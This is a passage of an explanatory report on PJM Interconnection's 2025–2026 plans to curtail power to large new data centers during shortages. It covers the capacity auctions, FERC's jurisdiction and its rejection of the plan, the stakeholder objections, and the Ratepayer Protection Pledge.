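# PJM's 2026 proposal to cut power to new data centers first

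## How PJM secures enough power, and who regulates it

PJM Interconnection operates the largest electricity grid in the United States, which serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. On 13 August 2026 it asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the national regulator that must approve its rules, to let it require some very large new users to reduce their demand before other customers in a power shortage. Under PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026), this requirement would apply to new sites with a peak demand of 50 megawatts (MW) or more, most of them data centers, unless they were backed by new generating capacity. FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October. It found that the plan intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared to be discriminatory, as Howland (2026) reported in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*.

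The shortage PJM feared is related to how it buys capacity, and FERC's two objections concern a 1935 federal statute. The dispute is hard to follow without some knowledge of both.

### Keeping the grid in balance

PJM owns no power plants or power lines. Its staff forecast demand, tell plants when to run and how much to produce, and check that no line carries more than it safely can. They also run the wholesale markets, where plant owners sell power to the companies that supply homes and businesses.

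Electricity supply has to match demand at every moment because the wires store almost no energy. The current on the American grid cycles 60 times a second, in step with the spinning generators that produce most of it. If customers draw more power than the plants put in, the extra energy comes from the generators' rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls. Automatic controls correct a small drop within seconds. If the drop is large, plants start to disconnect to protect their machinery, which removes more supply and can black out a whole region. Batteries can help cover a shortfall, but only if they have been charged beforehand.

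So an operator that has run out of supply must quickly lower demand. The crudest way is a rolling blackout, in which local utilities disconnect one group of neighborhoods, usually for about an hour, then restore it and disconnect the next, so that the grid as a whole keeps running. PJM calls an order for such cuts a "manual load dump", and it is the last resort in its emergency procedures. The August plan would have put cuts to new data centers well before this step.

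### Capacity, and how much of it is enough

Energy is what a plant produces over time. A data center that draws 50 MW around the clock uses 1,200 megawatt-hours of energy a day. PJM separately buys capacity, which is a commitment to be able to produce energy when the grid needs it. Some plants run for only a few dozen hours a year, on the hottest afternoons or the coldest mornings. Without these plants there might be blackouts in those hours, but they earn little from selling energy, so capacity payments keep them in business.

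To decide how much capacity to buy, PJM simulates many possible years of weather, demand and plant breakdowns. It then finds the amount at which supply would fall short on about one day in ten years, on average across the simulated years. This amount is the reliability requirement. The standard counts days, so a brief, shallow shortfall counts the same as one that lasts from morning to midnight. If PJM ends up with less than the requirement, the chance of a shortage rises above the standard, but a blackout may still not happen, especially in a mild year with few breakdowns.

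A plant's full size is a poor guide to what it adds in a shortage. Gas plants break down or lose their fuel supply in extreme cold, the wind drops, and batteries run empty. PJM therefore counts only accredited capacity (in its own vocabulary "unforced capacity", or UCAP), the part of a plant's size on which it can rely in a shortage. Here is a hypothetical example, with invented percentages. A region has a reliability requirement of 1,300 MW and owns three resources:

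| Resource | Full size | Share accredited | Accredited capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas plant | 1,000 MW | 75% | 750 MW |
| Wind farm | 1,000 MW | 30% | 300 MW |
| Battery | 400 MW | 50% | 200 MW |
| Total | 2,400 MW | | 1,250 MW |

On paper the region has almost twice what it needs. By PJM's kind of count it is 50 MW short.

The percentages come from a method PJM calls effective load-carrying capability, which estimates how much a type of resource would help during the hours when shortages are likely. A battery's rating depends heavily on how long it can supply power. In the filing behind FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2026), a decision on faster grid connections for large plants, PJM counted at least four proposed battery projects that would reach 250 MW of accredited capacity with a four-hour duration, and eleven with a ten-hour duration. A plant's rating can also fall without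 any change to the plant if the likely hours of shortage shift, for example from summer evenings to winter mornings.

### The capacity auction

PJM buys most of its capacity in an auction for a "delivery year" that runs from June to May. Troutman Energy Report, a law firm's newsletter, describes how PJM arrives at the price. In outline:

1. PJM forecasts demand for the delivery year and calculates the reliability requirement.
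2. It draws a demand curve, which gives the price it will pay at each total quantity of capacity. The curve starts at a maximum price and slopes downward, because each further megawatt makes a shortage less likely by a smaller amount than the one before.
3. Owners of plants and batteries offer their accredited megawatts, each at a price in dollars per MW-day, which means dollars for each megawatt for each day of the year. Firms that organize demand response (customers who accept payment to reduce their use) can offer too. PJM stacks the offers from cheapest to dearest, and the stack forms the supply curve.
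4. The point where the two curves cross sets the quantity and the clearing price. Every seller whose offer PJM accepts receives that same price, including those who offered their capacity for nothing.
5. If the offers run out before the curves meet, PJM draws a vertical line from the end of the supply curve to the demand curve and takes the price at that point.

The sloping curve in step 2 reduces the price swings caused by small changes in supply, and it lets PJM buy somewhat more than the requirement when capacity is cheap. If PJM bought a fixed quantity instead, a small surplus would send the price toward zero and a small deficit would send it to the maximum.

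At $325 per MW-day, the gas plant in the example above would earn 750 MW × $325 × 365 days, or about $89 million a year, before selling any energy. In the July 2026 auction, which ended 6.8 gigawatts (GW) short of the requirement, PJM secured 138 GW for $16.4 billion, according to EUCI's *Facing economic capacity and regulatory pressures PJM offers new policies*. That total works out to roughly $325 per MW-day over a year.

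The $325 figure is the price cap. In February 2025 PJM proposed to lower its maximum price from about $500 per MW-day to about $325, and to add a floor of about $175, for the two delivery years from June 2026 to May 2028. FERC agreed, and in April 2026 it let PJM keep both limits for two more years, with annual adjustments. According to Troutman Energy Report, PJM argued that demand was growing fast, old plants were closing and new ones were slow to arrive. In those conditions, PJM said, the cap would protect customers from unnecessarily high prices, while the auction would still encourage owners to keep existing plants open.

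The cap has some justification, because if nobody can build a plant in time, a higher price mostly pays owners more for plants they already have. But once the price reaches $325, it stays there whether PJM is 1 GW or 10 GW short, so investors can't tell from the price how large the shortage is. FERC accepted the cap's extension as a temporary measure while PJM works on a wider reform of its markets.

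Timing makes the problem worse. PJM is supposed to hold the auction three years before the delivery year, which gives a winning bidder some time to build. But it has lately been running well behind schedule, and the December 2025 auction was for a year that begins in June 2027, only about 18 months later. In November 2026 Exelon, which owns several of the region's local utilities, asked FERC to order PJM to adopt a "prompt" auction, held shortly before the delivery year, as Howland (2026) reported in *Exelon, Invenergy complaints at FERC seek capacity market changes*. PJM would then have a much better forecast of demand, but hardly anyone could build a plant for that year in response to the auction.

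Load-serving entities, the companies that sell electricity to homes and businesses, pay the bill. Each pays roughly in proportion to its customers' share of demand in a few of the previous summer's highest hours, and passes the cost on in its rates. Because one price applies to every megawatt, growth in one group's demand can raise the bill for all the others, which is the source of much of the political anger about data centers in the region. For example, if new data centers pushed the clearing price from $200 to $325, a supplier whose households need 1,000 MW would pay about $119 million a year instead of $73 million, even though the households used no more power than before.

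### When an auction falls short

PJM must calculate how much capacity the region needs and report any shortfall, but no rule requires it to close the gap. In March 2026, FERC ruled on a complaint from PJM's independent market monitor, an outside firm that watches the markets for abuse and bad design. According to NYSRC's *FERC Denies PJM IMM Large Loads Complaint* (2026), a summary from New York's reliability council, the monitor asked FERC to rule that PJM may add large new data centers only when it can serve them reliably. FERC unanimously refused. It reasoned in part that national reliability standards require PJM to calculate needs and identify shortfalls, and that the monitor had not shown PJM would break any requirement if it lacked the authority to turn such customers away, according to RTO Insider's *FERC Denies Monitor Complaint to Establish PJM Authority to Reject Large Loads* (2026).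 The ruling left PJM without clear authority to make new data centers wait until the shortage ended.

PJM can also hold smaller follow-up auctions before the delivery year starts and try to get new plants connected sooner. In June 2026, in the order that mentions the batteries, FERC approved an express route for up to ten projects a year, each with at least 250 MW of accredited capacity and the backing of its state. Ten projects of the minimum size would add 2.5 GW, while the December 2025 auction had fallen 6.6 GW short. Even supporters of the express route spoke of plants that would start operating within 36 months. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, told FERC that ten projects a year was too few.

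PJM can also buy new capacity outside the auction under long contracts, but it needs FERC's permission for that as well. FERC gave only partial approval in September 2026, and PJM postponed the purchase, as Howland (2026) reported in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*. The federal government can keep old plants from closing. The Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) order of 21 August required two units of the Eddystone power station in Pennsylvania to remain available to PJM until 20 November.

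These measures all add or retain supply. If supply still falls short on a given day, PJM can call on demand response, ask plants to run at their emergency maximum, and have utilities lower the voltage slightly. Rolling blackouts are the last step. The August plan would have given PJM another option to try before blackouts. According to Power Magazine, a PJM representative stressed that the data centers would not face routine cuts, and that the plan would set an amount of demand that PJM could cut only when conditions on the day required it.

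### Who does what

When a large data center opens in Pennsylvania, PJM adds it to its forecasts and buys capacity for the region accordingly. A load-serving entity sells the data center electricity and pays PJM for the capacity needed to supply it. An electric distributor, the local utility, owns the wires and delivers the power. Pennsylvania customers can choose their supplier, so the distributor and the load-serving entity may be separate companies. In other parts of PJM's territory, such as most of Virginia, one utility usually does both jobs. The state utility commission oversees the distributor and sets the terms of local service. FERC approves the rules under which PJM forecasts demand, buys capacity and bills for it.

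Data centers are not PJM's customers in the ordinary sense, and PJM cannot disconnect them directly. In a shortage, PJM instructs the distributor, which carries out the cut. Under the August plan, PJM would still set how much demand had to come off in each utility's area, while states and utilities would identify the sites affected. Data centers that reduced their use might receive a credit, a matter that PJM (2026) left to the distributors, in coordination with their state regulators, in its July outline of the plan. PJM sought approval for the rule only from FERC, but several parts of it required the states' cooperation.

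### Federal and state powers

The Federal Power Act, whose main provisions date from 1935, divides the regulation of electricity by type of transaction. FERC regulates transmission between states and wholesale sales, meaning sales to buyers who will resell the electricity. The states regulate retail sales, meaning sales to the final user, along with local distribution and the building of power plants. A data center that buys power for its own computers is a retail customer. Some data centers use more electricity than a city, but the Act has no exception for size.

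The division between wholesale and retail regulation is less clear in practice, because each market affects the other. In 2016 the Supreme Court upheld a FERC rule on how much grid operators pay customers who reduce their use. The payments affect what people buy at retail, but the Court held that FERC was regulating the wholesale market in which the payments occur. Those customers took part voluntarily, whereas PJM's plan would have imposed a lower priority on certain retail customers as a condition of their service, which is much closer to what the states regulate.

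Federal and state officials had been debating the limits of federal authority over large power users for months before PJM filed its proposal in August 2026. In October 2025 the Secretary of Energy directed FERC to consider new rules for connecting these users to the transmission system. The department claimed that this would not infringe on state authority over retail sales or the siting of plants, but state regulators were not persuaded, according to the law firm White & Case. FERC eventually took a narrower course, shortly before PJM's filing. It issued orders to the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction about how their rules treat transmission service for large users, and expressly declined to claim new jurisdiction over connecting those users to the grid. SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026) notes that the question went largely to the states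 after FERC rejected PJM's proposal in October.

### Two ways to change a rule

PJM's rules are in a document called a tariff, which covers far more than prices. The Federal Power Act requires that everything in the tariff be "just and reasonable" and not "unduly discriminatory or preferential". The Act doesn't define these phrases, so their meaning comes from decades of decisions by FERC and the courts.

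Many prices can be "just and reasonable," as long as they are not so high that they are unfair to customers or so low that a supplier can't stay in business. For a rule that doesn't set a price, FERC asks whether it is a sensible way to meet a need of the grid and whether the evidence supports it.

A rule is "unduly discriminatory" if it treats customers or sellers in similar positions differently without a good reason. Almost every rule draws distinctions, so the main issue is usually whether the reason is good enough. For example, the 250 MW threshold for the express route shuts out many wind and solar projects, and several parties objected to it. FERC still accepted the route because it found the entry requirements tailored to the goal of adding a lot of capacity soon. Under PJM's August plan, two identical data centers could be treated differently in a shortage because one opened before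 June 2027 and the other after. Reasonable people disagree about whether the date is a good enough reason.

Under section 205 of the Act, PJM proposes a new rule and has to show that the rule meets both tests, but not that it is the best one available. In the express-route case, FERC told the objectors that it did not have to weigh the proposal against their alternatives. Unless FERC acts, a rule filed under section 205 can normally take effect after 60 days. The Federal Register (2026) notice of the August plan lists it as a section 205 filing, with comments due by 3 September and a requested starting date of 12 October, exactly 60 days after PJM filed. FERC decided three days before the 60 days ran out. FERC can accept a section 205 proposal, reject it or suggest modest changes, but the courts do not let it substitute its own scheme.

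To replace a rule already in force, FERC must use section 206. Either FERC or an outside party can open a case, but whoever challenges the rule must prove it unlawful before FERC can write a replacement. The market monitor's complaint failed to prove this. Blank Rome's *FERC Issues Order Clarifying Data Center and Large Load Interconnection Procedures* (2025) explains that FERC opened its own case about data centers built next to power plants in February 2025, when it ordered PJM to show why its existing rules were still lawful. That December, FERC found the rules too unclear and inconsistent to be just and reasonable, and directed PJM to offer these customers a choice of transmission services (FERC, *Item E-1, Docket Nos. EL25-49-000, et al*). On 18 June 2026, eight weeks before PJM filed its plan, FERC (2026) opened another section 206 case on PJM's rules for large users more generally.

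Sections 205 and 206 put the burden of proof on different parties, which favors the existing rule. If FERC rejects a section 205 filing, the existing rule stays in effect. PJM can then file a different proposal, or someone can try to prove under section 206 that the existing rule is unlawful.

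## 2025 to January 2026: the first shortfall and the first plan to curtail data centers

### The end of flat demand

At the end of 2025, PJM's record for peak demand was still the one set in the summer of 2006, about 165.6 GW. The region's economy had grown since then, but more efficient lighting, appliances and motors, and the loss of some heavy industry, had offset the effect on demand. In its long-term forecasts of 2021 and 2022, PJM predicted that the summer peak would rise by less than half a percent a year.

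By 2025 the forecast growth rate was about 3% a year, almost entirely because of data centers. Mills (2025), the chair of PJM's board, told members in August that PJM expected its peak to rise by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, about 30 GW of it from data centers. He warned of "a large cone of uncertainty" around the pace of growth. In January 2026 PJM still expected its peak to rise 17% by 2030, according to Bloomberg's *Largest US Power Grid Unveils Backup Plan for Reliability* (2026). PJM lowered its forecasts that autumn.

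Part of the uncertainty comes from how PJM builds its forecast. Its model projects ordinary growth from past trends, which are a poor guide to a new kind of customer that can need hundreds of megawatts at a time. So each utility sends PJM a list of the large projects it expects, and PJM adds those it accepts. But a developer planning one data center may apply to several utilities to see which can connect it soonest. If a developer applies for the same 300 MW project in Ohio, Pennsylvania and Virginia, and PJM accepts it from all three utilities, the forecast rises by 900 MW. Confidentiality agreements with the developer can keep the utilities from discovering the duplication.

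To identify duplicate requests, one organization proposed in PJM's *Critical Issue Fast Path* (2025), a collection of comments from members and others, that every project receive a tracking number. PJM's board adopted a simpler check in January 2026. Utilities must ask customers who have made no firm commitment whether they have applied elsewhere, and must report the duplicated megawatts. If a utility neither reports a figure nor justifies leaving it out, PJM removes all of those customers' requests from the forecast. This should catch some duplicates, but it depends on developers answering honestly.

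While forecast demand rose, old power plants were closing. The Department of Energy's fact sheet *Building A More Reliable And Affordable Electricity Supply For Americans* (2026) reported that nearly 17 GW closed between 2020 and 2025. It counted about 60 GW of past and planned closures from 2011 to 2028, 71% of them coal. Owners decide when to close their plants, usually because of cost, age or environmental rules, so the department's accusation that PJM "forced" the plants offline is misleading.

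Much of the planned replacement was solar and wind, which receive far less accredited capacity per megawatt than coal, gas or nuclear plants. Replacing 1 MW of one of those plants takes about 5.2 MW of solar or 14 MW of onshore wind, according to a PJM analysis cited in the law firm Jackson Walker's *White House, Governors, and PJM Respond to Grid Capacity Shortfall*.

New plants were also slow to come online. By August 2025, developers had signed agreements to connect 46 GW of projects to the grid, but many of the projects had not started construction. Mills blamed local siting disputes, permits and equipment shortages. An anonymous solar and battery developer objected that PJM misunderstood the business. The developer said that a connection agreement comes only about halfway through a project, when permits and equipment still have to be obtained.

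### Four auctions

The capacity price rose more than elevenfold in three auctions. The table shows the price for most or all of the region and what it would cost a supplier to buy 1,000 MW of capacity for a year.

| Delivery year (June to May) | Price per MW-day | Yearly cost of 1,000 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/2025 | $28.92 | $11 million |
| 2025/2026 | $269.92 | $99 million |
| 2026/2027 | $329.17 | $120 million |
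| 2027/2028 | $333.44 | $122 million |

Most of the jump came in the July 2024 auction for 2025/2026. Forecast demand had risen, plants had retired, and PJM was using a stricter accreditation method that lowered many gas plants' ratings. Governor Shapiro of Pennsylvania then filed a complaint with FERC, which led to the price cap. The next two auctions cleared at the cap, which varies slightly from year to year because PJM adjusts it for the accredited capacity of a model gas plant.

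PJM's market monitor attributed $7.3 billion of the $16.1 billion capacity bill for 2026/2027 to data centers, according to Energy Central's *Data centers ‘primary reason’ for high PJM capacity prices*. Some of those data centers existed only in forecasts, so customers were already paying for growth that might not come.

The July 2025 auction, for 2026/2027, barely met the reliability requirement. It attracted nearly 2,700 MW from new plants and upgrades, but forecast peak demand had risen by more than 5,400 MW, according to PJM's *2025 Year In Review Part II* (2026). The December 2025 auction fell 6,623 MW short of the requirement, the first shortfall since PJM introduced the auction in 2007. The July 2026 auction fell short by a similar amount.

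Most of the December shortfall came from higher demand. PJM secured 145,777 MW, including about 11,300 MW that some utilities had arranged for their own customers outside the auction. That total was only about 470 MW less than in July, but the reliability requirement rose by 6,295 MW, to 152,400 MW, as Langbein (2025) showed members in *27/28 BRA Results*. The forecast peak had grown by 5,250 MW, and data centers accounted for 5,100 MW of that, according to the electricity supplier Calpine Energy Solutions (2025). PJM required 0.926 MW of accredited capacity for each megawatt of forecast peak, so one year's growth in data centers added about 4,700 MW to the requirement, equal to about 70% of the shortfall.

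The price cap had little direct effect on the shortfall. Only 810 MW of offers were above the cap, according to PJM's *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Report* (2025), so PJM would still have been at least 5.8 GW short if it had accepted every offer. Without the cap, the price would have been $529.80. The cap may have discouraged some owners from offering new plants, but that effect is harder to measure.

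PJM said the shortfall did not mean there would be blackouts in 2027. It would still have 14.8% more capacity than its forecast peak demand, counting plants at their full size, compared with a target of 20%. A better forecast or a few delayed plant closures could also narrow the gap. Still, the December result strengthened the case for a plan that PJM had proposed in August and withdrawn in September.

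### Non-capacity-backed load

PJM's board opened an accelerated consultation on large new users on 8 August 2025. Members would debate proposals until November, and the board would then decide what to file with FERC. Ten days later, *Large Load Additions PJM Conceptual Proposal and Request for Member Feedback*, by PJM executives Bresler and Horger (2025), presented the first version of the plan to curtail data centers.

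PJM called the plan "non-capacity-backed load". If large new users caused a capacity auction to fall short, PJM would take enough of them out of the auction to close the gap. Those users would pay nothing for capacity, and in return PJM could have their demand reduced in a shortage before it called on demand response. Local utilities would have to be able to make the cut themselves, if necessary by opening the breaker that connects the site to the grid.

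The plan covered additions of 50 MW or more that utilities had reported for the forecast. Hospitals, water treatment plants and other critical facilities were exempt. Customers could avoid the new status, up to the accredited amount, by bringing new generation or joining demand response. PJM would first ask for volunteers. If too few came forward, it would divide the remaining megawatts among the utilities' areas. It would turn to large sites already in service only if the planned ones were not enough.

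In a revised version on 15 September, Horger (2025), in *Large Load Additions PJM CIFP initial proposal and Alternatives considered*, left out PJM's call for volunteers and based the assignments only on planned sites. The calculation was:

*Total to assign = the smaller of the shortage and the planned large load*

*A utility's share = total to assign × (planned large load in its area ÷ planned large load in all areas)*

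In one of Horger's examples, PJM needs 145,500 MW and the auction attracts 143,000 MW, leaving it 2,500 MW short. Utilities expect 3,000 MW of large new sites, so PJM assigns them the full 2,500 MW. A utility that expects 600 MW, a fifth of the total, has to find 500 MW. If utilities expected only 500 MW of large new sites, PJM would assign 500 MW and remain 2,000 MW short, because the plan did not require large users to make up for a shortage they had not caused.

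The state or utility, not PJM, would choose the individual customers, and it could pick volunteers or even an existing data center. PJM emphasized this point when critics questioned its legal authority.

The terms could be attractive to a data center with backup generators, which would save $118,625 a year for each megawatt at $325 per MW-day. Bresler and Horger estimated the fuel cost of running diesel generators at $284 per megawatt-hour. A site could run on diesel for about 417 hours a year before fuel used up the saving, and PJM expected to need far fewer. At 50 hours a year, a 500 MW site would save $52 million a year after paying for fuel. The estimate left out maintenance and did not apply to data centers without backup generators.

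### The objections

Almost every group in the market objected to some part of the plan. *Large Load Additions Stakeholder Feedback* (Horger, 2025) lists the topics each commenter raised, with PJM's replies. The objections were mainly of three kinds.

The first was jurisdiction. Microsoft, the Data Center Coalition (an industry group), the power producer Talen and the utility Exelon questioned whether PJM had the authority to do this, since the states regulate retail service. PJM replied that it was responsible for preventing blackouts and could already order utilities to reduce demand in an emergency. It said it would set only the size of the cut for each area, and the utility would pick the customers. This only partly answers the objection, because PJM would still have decided that the cuts had to come from large new users' share of demand.

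Opponents also called the plan discriminatory. One anonymous organization with a legal duty to serve its customers said PJM was singling out one class of user for its size and date of arrival, and predicted that the mandatory version "would almost certainly fail under FERC's nondiscrimination standards". The power producers Vistra and Calpine also raised the issue. PJM answered that it had limited the plan to the customers who were causing the shortage. Large industrial customers wanted the plan to include existing and smaller users as well.

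Power producers also objected that taking 2,500 MW of demand out of the auction would lower the clearing price, so investors would see a lower price in the years when the region most needed new plants. PJM acknowledged the effect but said the price would still exceed its estimate of what a new plant needs to earn from capacity. It added that the risk of having their power cut might give data centers a stronger incentive to arrange new supply than a high price would.

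Consumer and environmental groups worried about bills. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, estimated that data center growth would cost the public over $20 billion a year from 2028 to at least 2032, assuming that prices stayed at the cap even with the plan in place. Behr (2025) reported the estimate for E&E News in *PJM tries to ease threats to grid from supersize data centers*. A PJM spokesman told Behr that doing nothing would mean a higher risk of outages.

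The market monitor, Joe Bowring, wanted PJM to hold large new users in a queue until it could serve them reliably. PJM said it had no authority to do so, and Bowring later failed to get this stricter rule from FERC.

On 25 September PJM's outgoing chief executive, Manu Asthana, announced that PJM would withdraw the plan, according to the clean energy trade group Advanced Energy United. A week later Horger (2025), in *Large Load Additions CIFP Update*, attributed the change to "clear, overall stakeholder concern" about the compulsory element. The replacement was voluntary. Customers could join demand response or a looser version of an existing program, price-responsive demand, in which they promise to use less power once the energy price passes a level they have chosen. PJM does not buy capacity for the demand these customers promise to cut, so they do not pay for that capacity. PJM also proposed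 the express route for new power plants and postponed deciding who should lose power first.

Horger had made the main argument against this retreat in his slides two weeks earlier, when he considered a purely voluntary plan and warned that it might attract too few customers to reduce the risk of blackouts.

### The members' vote

PJM's members voted on twelve proposals on 19 November 2025. The members are divided into five groups: transmission owners, generation owners, electric distributors, other suppliers and end-use customers. In each group, a proposal scores between 0 and 1, equal to the share of votes in favor, not counting abstentions. To pass, a proposal needed a total of two-thirds of the five possible points, or about 3.33, and none came close, according to PJM's *Members Committee Two Hundred Seventy-second Meeting* (2025).

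| Proposal | Points out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Southern Maryland Electric Cooperative | 2.333 |
| Market monitor | 1.994 |
| PJM | 1.933 |
| Data Center Coalition, Pennsylvania governor's office, Exelon and PPL | 1.904 |
| LS Power | 1.176 |
| Pennsylvania and Maryland consumer advocates | 1.123 |
| State legislators and NRDC | 1.012 |
| Five others | 0.261 to 0.836 |

The leading proposal covered only price-responsive demand, Utility Dive reported, so its lead is weak evidence of what members thought about the larger problem. PJM's package received 27 yes votes, 40 no votes and 46 abstentions, even though it no longer contained compulsory cuts. Consumer advocates cast all nine no votes among end-use customers, according to PJM's *Supplemental Voting Results* (2025). Amazon's energy company voted yes, while the utilities serving most of Virginia and much of New Jersey voted no.

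The vote was advisory, so the decision went to the board. The board had hoped to file a plan with FERC in December but did not.

### 16 January 2026

The White House and the states acted first. On 16 January, Energy Secretary Chris Wright, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum and the governors of all 13 PJM states presented a statement of principles they had signed the day before. The statement was not binding, as Bloomberg's *Trump Pushes for Emergency Power Auction to Support AI Boom* (2026) noted, but their bipartisan alliance was hard for PJM to ignore.

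The signatories asked PJM to hold a special auction by September 2026 that would offer new power plants up to 15 years of guaranteed revenue. Data centers would pay for it unless they had obtained their own new capacity or agreed to have their power reduced, according to the Department of Energy's *Trump Administration Calls for Emergency Power Auction to Build Big Power Plants* (2026). They also wanted PJM to extend the price cap.

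Hours later, PJM's board published its own decision, *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (Mills, 2026). Mills, now also interim chief executive, announced the return of compulsory cuts under the name "connect and manage". New sites of 50 MW or more could connect without waiting for new power plants. If the companies supplying them had not secured enough new generation to match their growth, PJM could cut the uncovered demand before calling on demand response. Mills expected the cuts to be rare and brief, with many data centers switching to backup generators.

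The board credited the idea to the state legislators and NRDC, whose proposal had finished seventh in the November vote, and to the consumer advocates, whose proposal had finished sixth. The December shortfall came after the vote but before the board's decision, and Mills called it "a clear signal that current trends are not acceptable".

The table compares the versions.

| | August–September 2025 | October–November 2025 | January 2026 |
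|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory? | Yes, if an auction fell short (in August, after a call for volunteers) | No | Yes, for growth without new generation |
| Pays for capacity? | No | No, under price-responsive demand | Yes |
| Amount of demand affected | The shortage, at most | Whatever customers offered | All uncovered growth; PJM had yet to decide how to divide the cuts |
| Main ways to avoid compulsory cuts | New generation or demand response | Not needed | New generation |
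| Long-term purchase of new capacity | None | PJM invited discussion | PJM to start work at once |

In the biggest change, data centers facing earlier cuts would now pay for capacity, at roughly $60 million a year for a 500 MW site at the December price. Mills explained that supply was so tight that the price would probably stay at its maximum even if PJM removed these data centers from the auction. PJM would then buy the same capacity at the same price, and other customers would cover the data centers' share of the bill. This reasoning answered both the worry about bills and the power producers' complaint that the plan would lower prices.

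The change made the plan harder to defend as a fair exchange. Under the August 2025 version, data centers would have saved money by accepting less reliable power, but now they would pay the same capacity price as other customers and still lose power before them. The board argued that new users should have a reason to bring new supply, and that running data centers on backup generators for a few hours was better than a wider blackout that included homes.

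The other large addition was a backstop purchase of capacity outside the normal auction. PJM's rules allowed this only after three consecutive auctions had fallen short, and the board did not want to wait for two more. It told staff to design an earlier purchase and to consider charging the suppliers whose demand growth had left them short of capacity. Bloomberg noted that the board had not committed to 15-year contracts. Mills wanted the arrangement to be temporary because he did not think PJM should be the long-term buyer of power plants' capacity.

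The board declined to create the data center queue that the market monitor had proposed. Utilities and suppliers would still choose which customers' power to cut, under state rules.

NRDC welcomed the cuts as protection for households, but said in *PJM Board Announces Final Proposal to Address Data Center Demand* that they would not lower bills or clear the obstacles to new supply. At a members' meeting on 22 January, Mills called the politicians' intervention unexpected and unprecedented, according to Advanced Energy United, though he seemed to accept their September date for the backstop auction. The board wanted connect and manage in place by the end of 2026 and sent the details back to the members, who had not agreed on any of the twelve proposals in November.

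## February to July 2026: how PJM settled on the plan

PJM's members spent the first half of 2026 working on the two main parts of the board's January decision: early power cuts to data centers without new capacity, and the backstop purchase. By the end of June they had not endorsed any version of the cuts. They had endorsed a version of the purchase, but the board then rejected it. Meanwhile, the White House tried to protect households with a voluntary pledge, and PJM's market monitor tried to establish that PJM could turn away data centers it could not supply.

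### The Ratepayer Protection Pledge

In his State of the Union address on 24 February, President Trump announced a pledge intended to stop data centers from raising other people's electricity bills. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed it at the White House on 4 March. According to EPA (2026), the federal environmental agency, the signatories made five promises:

- to build, bring or buy new power supply for their data centers
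- to pay for all the new power lines and other delivery equipment
- to pay the rates they negotiate with utilities, whether or not they use the electricity
- to invest in local hiring and training
- to coordinate with grid operators, including by making backup generators available when power is scarce

A company that kept its promises on power supply and generators would have faced little risk from the cuts PJM's board announced in January.

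But nothing forces the companies to keep these promises. Trump's 4 March proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), declares the commitments national policy but sets no penalty or deadline. The companies are to "voluntarily negotiate" their rates with utilities and states. The law firm McDermott calls the pledge nonbinding in *White House’s “BYOG” policy creates opportunities* (2026).

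The missing deadline matters a great deal to a grid operator. If a company opens a data center in 2028 and contracts with a gas plant that will open in 2032, it has arguably kept its word, but the region has to supply the data center from existing plants for four years.

On 23 July Trump announced that 23 governors, all Republicans, and at least 187 companies, including 55 utilities and 27 data center developers, had signed the pledge (Boak and Daly, 2026, *Trump promises cheaper power from data centers*, Associated Press). The governors of Virginia and Pennsylvania, both Democrats, had therefore not signed. Democratic governors said the White House had not approached them (Guillén, 2026, *Trump expands data center power price pledge*).

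The administration claimed that the pledge now covered 80% of the power delivered to American homes and businesses. That figure presumably counts all the electricity that the signing utilities sell, so it doesn't measure how many data centers pay their own way. The White House's *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026) gives seven examples of savings or self-supply, such as $1.4 billion in savings for customers in Indiana over 15 years. All seven come from utilities or sites outside PJM's market.

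Matthew Freedman, a lawyer for a California consumer group, told Boak and Daly that the companies signing the pledge were also opposing state legislation that would hold them to it. A committee of the House of Representatives had approved a bill that would turn one of the five promises into law by making data centers pay for grid upgrades.

Even with the pledge, the White House still wanted PJM to act. On the day of the expansion, a spokeswoman complained that PJM had failed to carry out the January statement of principles and urged it to do so "before it is too late".

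### The market monitor's complaint

PJM's market monitor, Joe Bowring, thought that PJM already had a way to protect other customers, which was to make new data centers wait. His firm had asked FERC to confirm this on 25 November 2025, six days after the members' vote. The argument in Monitoring Analytics' *Complaint of the Independent Market Monitor for PJM* (2025) runs roughly as follows:

1. PJM has a duty to provide reliable service to all its customers.
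2. Service is reliable only if there are enough power lines and enough generating capacity, including a reserve.
3. PJM does not have enough capacity for the data centers that want to connect. Its own proposals for compulsory cuts concede this.
4. No rule permits PJM to add service that it knows it cannot provide reliably. It can therefore put new data centers in a queue until there is enough capacity.

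Bowring's firm also cited the FERC order that set out the duties of regional grid operators, which says an operator must have the authority to review and approve requests for new connections. The firm added that PJM had neither the authority nor the practical ability to enforce cuts to particular data centers, so other customers could end up sharing the blackouts. Those customers were already sharing the cost of existing and expected data centers, which the firm estimated had added $16.6 billion to the bills from two capacity auctions.

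PJM (2025) called the complaint "procedurally and substantively deficient" and accused the monitor of trying to limit its board's choices. PJM argued that the monitor was asking for a declaration of what the rules meant, although he had filed a complaint that the rules were unlawful.

On 23 March 2026 FERC found that the monitor had not proved that PJM's rules were unlawful or that PJM was breaking any requirement. FERC recognized a duty to calculate needs and report shortfalls, which is narrower than the duty in the first step of Bowring's argument. FERC also found that the complaint did not meet basic procedural requirements, but it stressed that this was "unrelated to the gravity of the issues", according to NYSRC. FERC therefore did not have to decide whether PJM could ever refuse a data center.

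The dispute split groups that often side together. RTO Insider reported that consumer advocates from five states supported Bowring and wrote that PJM "can and must say 'no'" to data centers until there was enough capacity. Two environmental groups, NRDC and the Sierra Club, opposed the complaint because they considered the request too vague and thought it would intrude on the states' powers. Power producers and the Data Center Coalition also opposed it. Governor Shapiro of Pennsylvania agreed that PJM had no way to moderate the growth in demand, but he preferred building power plants faster and giving data centers incentives to use less power in a shortage to having PJM ration connections.

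With the queue at least temporarily blocked, PJM had to plan for data centers that would connect before there was enough capacity. FERC said in its order that it expected PJM to file a connect-and-manage plan.

### Three paths for the market

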